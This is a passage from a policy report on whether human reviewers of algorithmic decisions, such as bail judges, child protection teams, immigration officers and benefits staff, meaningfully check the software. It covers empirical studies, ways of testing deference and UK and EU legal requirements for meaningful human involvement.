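The misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every extra 100 people released. If that continues and all 1,000 are released, 16%, or 160 people, would commit misconduct. Judge B's 900 releases account for 126 of them, so the 100 people she detained would have accounted for about 34. Her overrides picked out people with roughly twice the average risk.

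That still doesn't show that she did better than the tool. Nor does a low misconduct rate, since Judge A has the lowest partly because she detains the most people. A fairer test compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose the tool detained the 100 people with the highest scores, the same number Judge B detained, and the same method shows that 13% of the other 900 would commit misconduct. Judge B's rate is 14%, so she does slightly worse than the tool, but better than the 16% expected from choosing at random.

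Comparing judges with the tool at equal release rates also avoids penalising a judge merely for being strict. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskiest, but wants to detain more people, will override it often and still match its misconduct rate at the same release rate.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there work rotating shifts, so defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

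These overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rates. Some 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have reduced misconduct by making their overrides at random. Most would have predicted misconduct better by following the tool, even though their override rate of 18% was well above the 5% reported in Spain.

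The override rate wouldn't have identified the more accurate judges either, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

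These results depended on random assignment. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only have said that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about the detainees.

The method also needs a clear goal and a lot of data. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions. It would be a poor measure in sentencing, where judges may have other aims. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the individual estimates were too imprecise to show reliably which judges beat the algorithm. A small office could at best use the method to learn about its reviewers as a group.

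### Jumps at a cut-off

Cut-offs can show whether a tool influences decisions even when nobody knows the outcomes. People just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same risk, but the tool displays different results for them. If decisions change sharply at the cut-off, the likely reason is what the tool displayed.

The bail judges' release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation switched from release to detention. The judges therefore deferred to the tool to some extent, even though they overrode more than half of its detention recommendations.

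The benefits office, whose software recommends granting claims that score 50 or more, could run the same check. Suppose inspectors find that 46% of claims scoring 49 and 50% of those scoring 50 are valid. Reviewers who judged each file independently would grant slightly more claims at 50 than at 49. If the office's reviewers instead override 2% of recommendations at every score, they will grant 2% of claims at 49 and 98% at 50. Because claims at the two scores are almost equally likely to be valid, the recommendation must be determining almost all of the decisions.

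This test fails if staff can change the inputs to push a case over the cut-off, as some Catalan prison staff did. The cases on either side would then differ in ways the score doesn't measure. An unusual number of cases just past the cut-off is a warning sign of this.

A jump also doesn't show which part of the display caused it. At the bail cut-off, the risk score that judges saw went from 5 to 6 when the recommendation changed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk information using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk.

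Albright compared how decisions changed after the new policy on each side of the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions without money bail became about 40% more common among people just below the line. Some of this increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the policy also required them to consider those levels. To estimate how often judges had ignored them, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common near the line between moderate and high risk.

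Judges also became more lenient, by about 15 percentage points, towards people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about these people from the risk level.

Albright argues that a recommendation lets judges share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In either case, they changed their decisions without receiving a better prediction.

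### A fault on a child abuse hotline

The software fault at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County provides a different kind of test. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool displayed scores that were wrong, usually by a small margin. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

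Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the display, they would have treated families with the same displayed score alike, so they were evidently using other information.

Comparing referrals with the same correct score but different displayed scores also shows how much the display influenced workers. The tool was supposed to flag the highest-risk referrals for mandatory investigation. Among referrals that should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster care risk score was more than 12 points too low.

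Workers were less successful with false alarms. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a referral marked as mandatory. They noticed some of the mistaken marks but still investigated 57% of the referrals that had one, compared with 66% of all referrals marked as mandatory.

Later outcomes suggest that the workers' extra investigations were worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. No such figure exists for families whom workers decided not to investigate, so selective labels limit this result too.

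De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegation and look up the original records, and that they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. A reviewer who saw only the tool's summary of a file would have seen the same false zeros that the tool used.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest. The "correct" score was also only the tool's intended prediction, which could itself be wrong. Planted errors always carry the risk that reviewers will recognise them as a test. A real fault avoids that risk, but real families bear the consequences.

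### Child protection teams with and without a score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado. Teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial included 4,681 children over 17 months, and workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions.

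The researchers measured harm through hospital records, which include injuries whether or not social workers have investigated the family. Injury-related hospitalisations were 6 percentage points (29%) lower among children for whom teams could see a score. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall.

The workers did not achieve this by following the score, since access to the tool did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they instead paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody of the child. The tool used only past records, so the workers had important information that it lacked. Grimon and Mills conclude that requiring investigation of every high-scoring family would probably not have helped, because workers could recognise high-scoring children who were in little danger.

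Workers with the score also seemed to prevent at least as much harm as the algorithm would have prevented alone, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, but this estimate was imprecise. The hospital results come from 3,431 children who entered during the trial's first year. The researchers had not specified that subgroup in advance, though they found similar results for the full sample.

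Access to a score had much smaller effects in another county, in the western United States. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a technical limitation that let teams see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Their data contained about 130,000 records of children in referrals from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to choose a less intrusive kind of investigation more often. These effects faded, even as teams consulted the tool more.

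The scores were colour-coded, which made it possible to test the effect of colour at the cut-offs. Most colour changes had no clear effect, but teams investigated more families where the colour changed from orange to red, even though the agency had never said that red meant "investigate".

This study is weaker than the Colorado trial because morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers could not tell how large that gap had been before the tool arrived, because the timestamps were unreliable. They used statistical adjustments to compensate, but the sessions may still have differed in ways unrelated to the tool.

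Recordings of meetings give a better idea of why a score might have so little effect. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado. Some teams had access to a risk score, which they were supposed to look up after their initial discussion. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Both times, the score was high and the team decided to take the report more seriously.

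Workers readily accepted scores that matched their view and ignored scores in the middle of the range. If a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old records. This objection was often reasonable, since the tool did not take the new report into account. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw workers question a score that matched their view. Workers seem to have used the tool more to confirm their decisions than to test them.

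The transcripts can't show whether the workers or the scores were right. The workers also knew researchers were recording them, so they may have discussed cases more carefully.

### The US immigration detention tool

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) appear to have deferred far more. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment rates how dangerous people facing deportation are and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends whether to detain them. An officer and a supervisor can override the recommendation. Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* reported that ICE's New York office decided to release about 47% of low-risk detainees until June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019.

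The numbers come from a court statement, *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), and are not quite comparable. The 47% consists of 40% whom officers released outright and 7% whom they released on bond, while the 3% excludes releases on bond. Including them raises the later figure to just under 4%, which is still far below 47%.

During this period, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend bond in February 2015 and release in June 2017. Defense One (2018) quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying that it removed the release recommendation to align the process with an executive order on immigration enforcement. The policy that led to this change in the tool could also have influenced officers directly.

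The dates suggest that it did. By subtraction, Hausman's figures imply that the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people between January and 5 June 2017, before it lost that option. Officers released 31 of the 155 and offered bond to one, so they must have overridden at least 116 of the 148 recommendations, or 78%. They released 20% of low-risk people in this period, compared with 42% in 2016. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) similarly found that officers began rejecting release recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed.

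After the change, ICE also detained most low-risk people without a recommendation from the tool to do so. In 2018, the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people in New York and left the decision on the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163, so the tool had made no recommendation for at least 139 of those detained.

However, the software did have some effect of its own. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the June 2017 change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. A gradual change in policy or in the people ICE arrested can't easily explain such a sudden drop. The software began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases, yet officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before.

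Automation bias alone is an unlikely explanation for these officers' behavior. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention ones. A general tendency to trust the software should have made them follow both. Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect officers' lack of independence from their managers. He notes that ICE changed the scores for the risk of absconding at the same time, so he can't say how much of the effect came from the recommendations.

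According to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), detainees who sued ICE used the same data to argue that its New York office had adopted a "no-release policy". Such a policy fits the evidence better than automation bias does, although both could have played a role.

Officers continued to follow most detention recommendations years later. HSToday reports that in the 2022 and 2023 financial years, ICE released about 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. Government inspectors examined 266 of those releases and found that 71% lacked sufficient justification. Some of these releases may have been wrong, or officers may have had good reasons and recorded them badly. But officers have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the tool, so checking releases alone could make them even less willing to override it.

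### Why deference varies

The child protection teams mostly saw a number and had to decide for themselves what to do about it. Bail judges in Kentucky and immigration officers saw an officially backed recommendation, and their decisions changed much more when the recommendation did. This suggests that deference depends heavily on how the organisation presents the tool's output and what it expects staff to do with it. But the jobs differ in many other ways, and only Albright's study isolates the effect of a recommendation.

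Whether overrides improve decisions probably depends on what reviewers know. Child protection workers had details of a new allegation that the tool didn't use. The bail judges generally decided from a short written report before the hearing, and most used its extra details badly. An organisation that wants useful overrides should therefore ask what information its reviewers can get that is unavailable to the tool.

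### Testing reviewers with a software update

Few organisations can randomise who sees a recommendation across a whole county, but nearly all update their software. An update is a useful test of deference if it changes the recommendations while the cases stay the same.

Suppose the benefits office installs a new version of its software that is stricter about irregular earnings. In the three months before the update, the software recommended granting 80% of claims involving irregular earnings, and reviewers granted 79%. In the three months after, it recommends granting 60%, and reviewers grant 61%. To check whether the claims have changed, the office runs the old version on the new claims and finds that it would still have recommended granting 80%.

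The reviewers' decisions moved by 18 of the 20 percentage points. To keep their earlier standard and grant 79%, they would have had to override at least 19% of the new recommendations. Yet their disagreement rate could be 2% both before and after the update, so the rate alone would not show that the reviewers had changed their standard along with the software.

If reviewers' decisions change when the software is updated, this shows that the software influences decisions, but not that it makes them worse. The new version may have corrected an old error, and reviewers may have learned from the correction. To find out, inspectors can check a sample of the claims on which the two versions disagree.

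The office should also look at claims on which both versions make the same recommendation. If reviewers start refusing more of those too, something other than the update is affecting them, such as a new instruction from managers. The immigration case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an update from that of another change made at the same time. The office can make this much easier by keeping the old version, recording the exact date of the change, and using the new version on a randomly chosen half of its claims for the first month.

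## What regulators expect, and what to do when review adds little

An office has not necessarily broken the law if these tests show that its reviewers correct few of the software's errors. The legal question under UK and EU data protection law is whether a person genuinely took part in each decision, and reviewers can read every file carefully and still miss most errors. An office with near-perfect software can also get into legal trouble if its staff confirm recommendations without reading the files.

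### The UK test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in making it. The safeguards apply if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as a decision to grant or refuse a benefit does.

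*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, gives the most detailed account of what "meaningful" requires. Reviewers should have the authority to change a decision and should assess it while they still can. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. Organisations should record how the reviewer was involved. Someone who only enters the data or helped to design the system doesn't count as a reviewer.

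This is demanding for the benefits office. Its two full-time reviewers have about five minutes for each of the 40,000 claims, but a proper check takes 20. If they check 9,900 claims properly and click to confirm the other 30,100 without reading them, those 30,100 decisions probably still count as solely automated under the draft.

A harder case is a reviewer who reads the file, forms a view and then drops it when the software disagrees, as the benefits reviewers did on 60 of 70 claims. They had the authority to overrule the software, and they looked at the evidence. It is unclear from the draft whether people who nearly always give way have real influence over the outcome. The office would have a better defence if its records showed why the reviewers changed their minds, for example because they had missed a payslip.

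The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Its schedule gives "Winter 2026" for the final text. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the text as forthcoming on 13 November, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

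### Recruiters who only glance at low scores

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO also spoke with 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most thought their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO found, in *Meaningful human involvement*, that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

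One case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate but in practice concentrates on the green ones, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, although the manager makes each one manually.

An overall disagreement rate can easily hide this. Suppose a tool recommends interviewing 200 of 1,000 applicants and rejecting the other 800. The manager reads the 200 applications carefully and rejects 80 of them, then rejects the rest after a glance. The disagreement rate is 8%, higher than the figure reported for the Spanish tools, yet 800 people have had no real review. The employer would notice this only by calculating separate rates for the interview and rejection recommendations.

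Evidence from thirty employers can't show how common the practice is across the country, but it does give a reason to distrust organisations' reports about themselves. In a survey of organisations that use AI, cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% said they checked automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight, but the recruiters in the case study could also have truthfully said that they checked outputs.

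The ICO lets employers either make sure that someone properly reviews every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards.

### EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps the stricter rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights. For two of these exceptions, that explicitly includes a chance to contest the decision with a human being, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains.

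Adding human review doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose customers include banks. According to a summary published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability falls under Article 22 even if a person makes the final decision. In such cases, the court treated calculating the score as the automated decision, so an agency that sells scores can't escape the rule just because its customers have people review them.

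A 2% disagreement rate is relevant to whether decisions depend mainly on a score, but it doesn't prove that they do, because reviewers could have reached the same decisions without the score. The benefits office has more direct evidence, because when a software update changed the recommendations, the reviewers' decisions shifted by almost as much.

Mistakes about Article 22 can be expensive. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*) for unlawful automated decisions and for giving drivers too little information. Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The company has appealed, and Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that it calls the fine disproportionate and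 says people now take part in these decisions. Because the complaint concerned automatic suspensions, the case gives little guidance on reviewers who look at a file and almost always agree with the recommendation.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include some tools used in hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding outputs and staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

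Neither article applies to these systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before its date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

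### What regulators suggest measuring

Regulators' practical advice has moved closer to the tests researchers use. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published a guide to human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), recommends tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for investigation.

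The draft also suggests giving reviewers deliberately wrong outputs ("mystery shopping") and regularly having them decide cases without the algorithm. Where an algorithm selects people for investigation, the organisation could add some people at random, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the queue deserves suspicion. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, depending on how managers explain and use the monitoring.

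In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued them a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its suggested measures include error detection rate and override frequency. It also recommends testing staff periodically without the system and planting anomalies where this won't harm anyone. It covers working conditions too, with a maximum caseload per shift and a right to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.

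The EDPS checklist, the Dutch consultation draft and the ICO's draft guidance don't set a numerical override rate, and the published summaries of the final Dutch guide don't mention one. Not setting a rate is sensible, because the right rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. Without a set rate, an organisation can't defend itself by pointing to a 5% override rate, or lose its case just because the rate is 2%.

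The checklist suggests a sampling rate, with 10% of decision logs as an example. At the benefits office, that would be 4,000 decisions a year. Regrading them all at 20 minutes each would take about 1,330 hours, most of one employee's working year. Regrading a random sample of 500, plus extra overrides, would answer most of the office's questions in much less time.

The EDPS describes the checklist as an aid to self-assessment and doesn't present evidence that each measure works. An office could adopt every measure and still have reviewers who catch few errors, though it would have the figures to find this out.

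### Making it easier to disagree

Suppose the benefits office finds that its reviewers catch 16% of the software's errors, as they did in the test of 500 claims. Each year they correct 640 of the 4,000 errors and introduce 160 new ones, which leaves 3,520 wrong decisions. The right next step depends on why the catch rate is low.

If reviewers recognise errors but confirm them anyway, the organisation should make rejecting a recommendation as easy and safe as accepting it. The clearest support comes from Polish job centres, where a client adviser cited by the Dutch authority recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The complaint about IPIC, the UK immigration tool, raises a similar concern that rejecting a recommendation creates extra work. But neither case shows how much review improves once an organisation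 removes these obstacles.

At the benefits office, the improvement might be small. The signal detection model predicted that more willingness to override would prevent at most about 120 wrong decisions a year.

The change would take little time, though. If reviewers spent half a minute giving a reason for each confirmation, it would take about 330 hours a year, or 33 if they did so for only a random tenth of confirmations. The office could instead stop asking for reasons altogether, but it would lose information that helps it repair the software. Changing the interface would also take fairly little effort, but the experiments on explanations and warnings give little reason to expect such changes to help much on their own.

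### Giving reviewers more time

Smaller caseloads help if reviewers would find the errors with more time. The EDPS recommends a limit on cases per shift, while the Dutch authority says no single review time is right for every kind of decision. The two positions are compatible if each office sets its own limit after timing real reviews.

If a 20-minute check finds 80% of errors and introduces none, checking every claim would leave 800 wrong decisions instead of 3,520. The benefits office would need about eight reviewers rather than two. The six extra employees would work 9,900 hours to prevent 2,720 wrong decisions, or about 3.6 hours for each error prevented. That seems worth the money if a wrongly refused claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent, but not if most errors change the payment by only a few pounds.

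The 80% is the weakest part of this calculation. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no queue of patients waiting and still followed many of the wrong recommendations. Reviewers with more time may also finish earlier instead of checking more carefully. Before hiring anyone, the office should halve the caseload for a randomly chosen group of reviewers and compare their catch rate with the other reviewers'.

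### Choosing which cases people review

A less time-consuming option is to have people review only the claims where they are most likely to help. In the earlier example, the software is wrong on 1,600 of the 4,000 claims that score between 45 and 55. If a 20-minute check again finds 80% of errors, reviewers who checked just those claims would correct 1,280 errors in about 1,330 hours. That is twice as many as they correct now, in less than half the time.

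This works only if the reviewers are good at the cases they receive. Claims near the cut-off may be difficult for people too, because the evidence is ambiguous or the rules are unclear. The office also should not send reviewers the cases where they disagree most with the software. The bail judges overrode more than half of the algorithm's detention recommendations, and most of them made worse predictions than it did. A test of reviewers' first judgements, broken down by type of claim, is a better guide because it shows where they are right more often than the software.

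The other 36,000 claims would get no review, and 2,400 of them would contain errors. Under the ICO's draft guidance, all 36,000 decisions would be solely automated, so an office that chooses this option for its accuracy also has to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

It could still use some of the time it saves to check a random sample of those 36,000 claims. Otherwise, it wouldn't notice if the software started making confident mistakes, such as misreading a new style of payslip.

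### Adding an independent reader

If reviewers do well alone but change correct answers after seeing the recommendation, the office can have someone decide without seeing it. The simulated tie-break procedure in *Beyond AI advice* improved overall accuracy but did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal or other serious effects, with a documented way to settle disagreements.

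Doing this for every claim would be very expensive, so the office might start with refusals. Suppose the software recommends refusing 10,000 claims and is wrong on 3,000 of them. Suppose also that a reader who sees only the file disagrees with the software as often as the benefits reviewers did in their first judgements, on 60% of the wrong refusals and about 9% of the right ones. An inspector would then have about 2,420 disagreements to settle.

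If the inspector is always right, 1,800 wrong refusals become grants. Reviewers now correct at most 640, even if every error they catch is a wrong refusal. The readers and the inspector would need about 4,140 hours a year, which is the work of two and a half employees. Smaller caseloads would correct more errors but would take 9,900 extra hours, more than twice as many. Using readers and an inspector also depends less on reviewers resisting a recommendation they have already seen.

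The second reader has to be independent in practice. If the reader can see the first decision, or knows that the inspector always sides with the software, much of the benefit will disappear. Adding more readers also cannot correct a claim when the file contains the wrong salary.

### Repairing or withdrawing the tool

The office may gain more from repairing the software than from improving its reviewers. If the software's error rate fell from 10% to 8% and reviewers stayed equally careful, there would be about 670 fewer wrong decisions a year, compared with the net 480 that review currently prevents. Reviewers might become somewhat less careful as the software improved, but the repair could still easily prevent more wrong decisions than review does.

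The EDPS goes further, saying that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm isn't ready for use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Frequent overrides can therefore point to a problem with the system, even when the reviewers are doing excellent work. An employer whose reviewers correct 4,000 errors a year should ask why so many corrections are needed.

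Whether to withdraw the software depends on how accurate reviewers are without it. The benefits reviewers got 12% of their first judgements wrong, compared with 8.8% of their final decisions. If they decided every claim alone with a 12% error rate, withdrawing the software would add 1,280 wrong decisions a year, and the office would need about eight reviewers to read all the files. But if they got only 4% wrong when working alone, as in an earlier example, keeping the software would do more harm than good. Their unaided accuracy may also recover after a few months without the software, or fall below the test result once the queue builds up.

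Repairing the software also takes time and money, and the office may depend on a supplier who controls it. In the meantime, the office can reduce the harm by switching off recommendations for the types of claim the software handles worst.

### Treating the decision as automated

If human review adds little and the office can't improve it cheaply, the office can stop presenting the decisions as human ones. In the UK, it would then have to tell people about the automated decision, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists guidance on each of these duties.

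Without this review, the benefits office would save 3,300 reviewer hours a year but make 480 more wrong decisions before any appeals. Review now takes almost seven hours for each wrong decision it prevents, so the office could plausibly do better by spending that time on people who challenge a decision. They can give reviewers information that isn't in the file, such as a missing document or the reason for an unusual payment.

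This would leave fewer wrong decisions only if appeals corrected over 480 more errors a year than they do now. If the software wrongly refuses 3,000 claims, more than 16% of those claimants would have to appeal and win, on top of those who already do. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its automated denials. The office would need to make appeals much easier and explain each refusal clearly, and even then appeals would correct few wrong grants.

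The law may also rule this option out. In the UK, a decision that uses health data, as a decision on a disability claim might, must meet extra conditions set out by the ICO. In the EU, an office without a law authorising the automated decision would probably struggle to find another exception, since people who depend on a benefit are hardly free to refuse consent.

Staff who hear appeals can also defer to the software, as the second Cigna doctor may have done in upholding the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test. An office that moves its reviewers from routine claims to appeals should therefore test their catch rate on appeals too.

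### Whether required review protects bad tools

Some critics think laws requiring human review can make flawed tools more acceptable than they should be. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The mistakes remain, but the promise of review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it might otherwise struggle to justify.

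At the benefits office, for example, a minister might object to software that gets 4,000 claims a year wrong. Hearing that a trained person checks every decision might reassure the minister, but those checks reduce the number of wrong decisions by only 480. If a newspaper then reports a serious mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, much as Elish describes in her account of the moral crumple zone. The Dutch authority cites a similar warning, given by Green and the researcher Ben Wagner at a 2024 event, that human intervention can become a band-aid on a broken process.

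Green would put more of the burden on institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification and evidence, and the agency should need democratic approval. This process would take time and might delay tools that are better than the people they assist. But it would force the agency to run at least some of the tests in this report before the algorithm's recommendations could affect anyone's benefits.

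How far Green's argument applies depends partly on whether people can't do the job. The bail judges' results support his claim that they can't, but the trial with child protection teams in Colorado is evidence against it, apparently because the teams knew things the score left out. His claim is therefore too pessimistic for some jobs, but an agency shouldn't assume its own reviewers resemble the Colorado teams until it has tested them.

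His claim that review legitimises flawed tools is harder to test, since it depends on what agencies would have done without the promise of review. Formal review doesn't prevent a government from dropping a tool. Poland abandoned its profiling system even though clerks could change every profile, but only after about five years.

Defenders of human review reply that correcting errors is only part of its purpose. A claimant may need someone to hear an appeal, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. People can also notice circumstances the software's designers never considered. For example, the Dutch authority says an algorithm might misinterpret an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. It cites Reuben Binns to support the view that people should attend to the individual case while algorithms reflect general patterns.

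Accuracy figures can easily miss this benefit. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 benefit claims involve unforeseen circumstances. A random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, so the catch rate would be almost no guide to how reviewers handle such cases. Inspectors might even count a humane exception as an error if they judged the claim only by the standard rules.

This argument supports having people who can depart from the software, but it is a weak defence of confirming recommendations without opening the file. A reviewer who hasn't opened the file won't notice that an address is protected and can't give the claimant an honest explanation of the decision. Defenders of review should therefore also want evidence that reviewers examine the files. The office could plant copies of unusual claims and see whether reviewers investigate them, or ask reviewers to explain a sample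 of the refusals they confirmed.

If reviewers handle unusual claims well, the office may not need them to confirm every routine one. It could give claimants a direct way to reach a person, and staff could look for signs of trouble before a refusal takes effect. It shouldn't rely on appeals alone, because a claimant in hospital may not open the refusal letter until the appeal deadline has passed.
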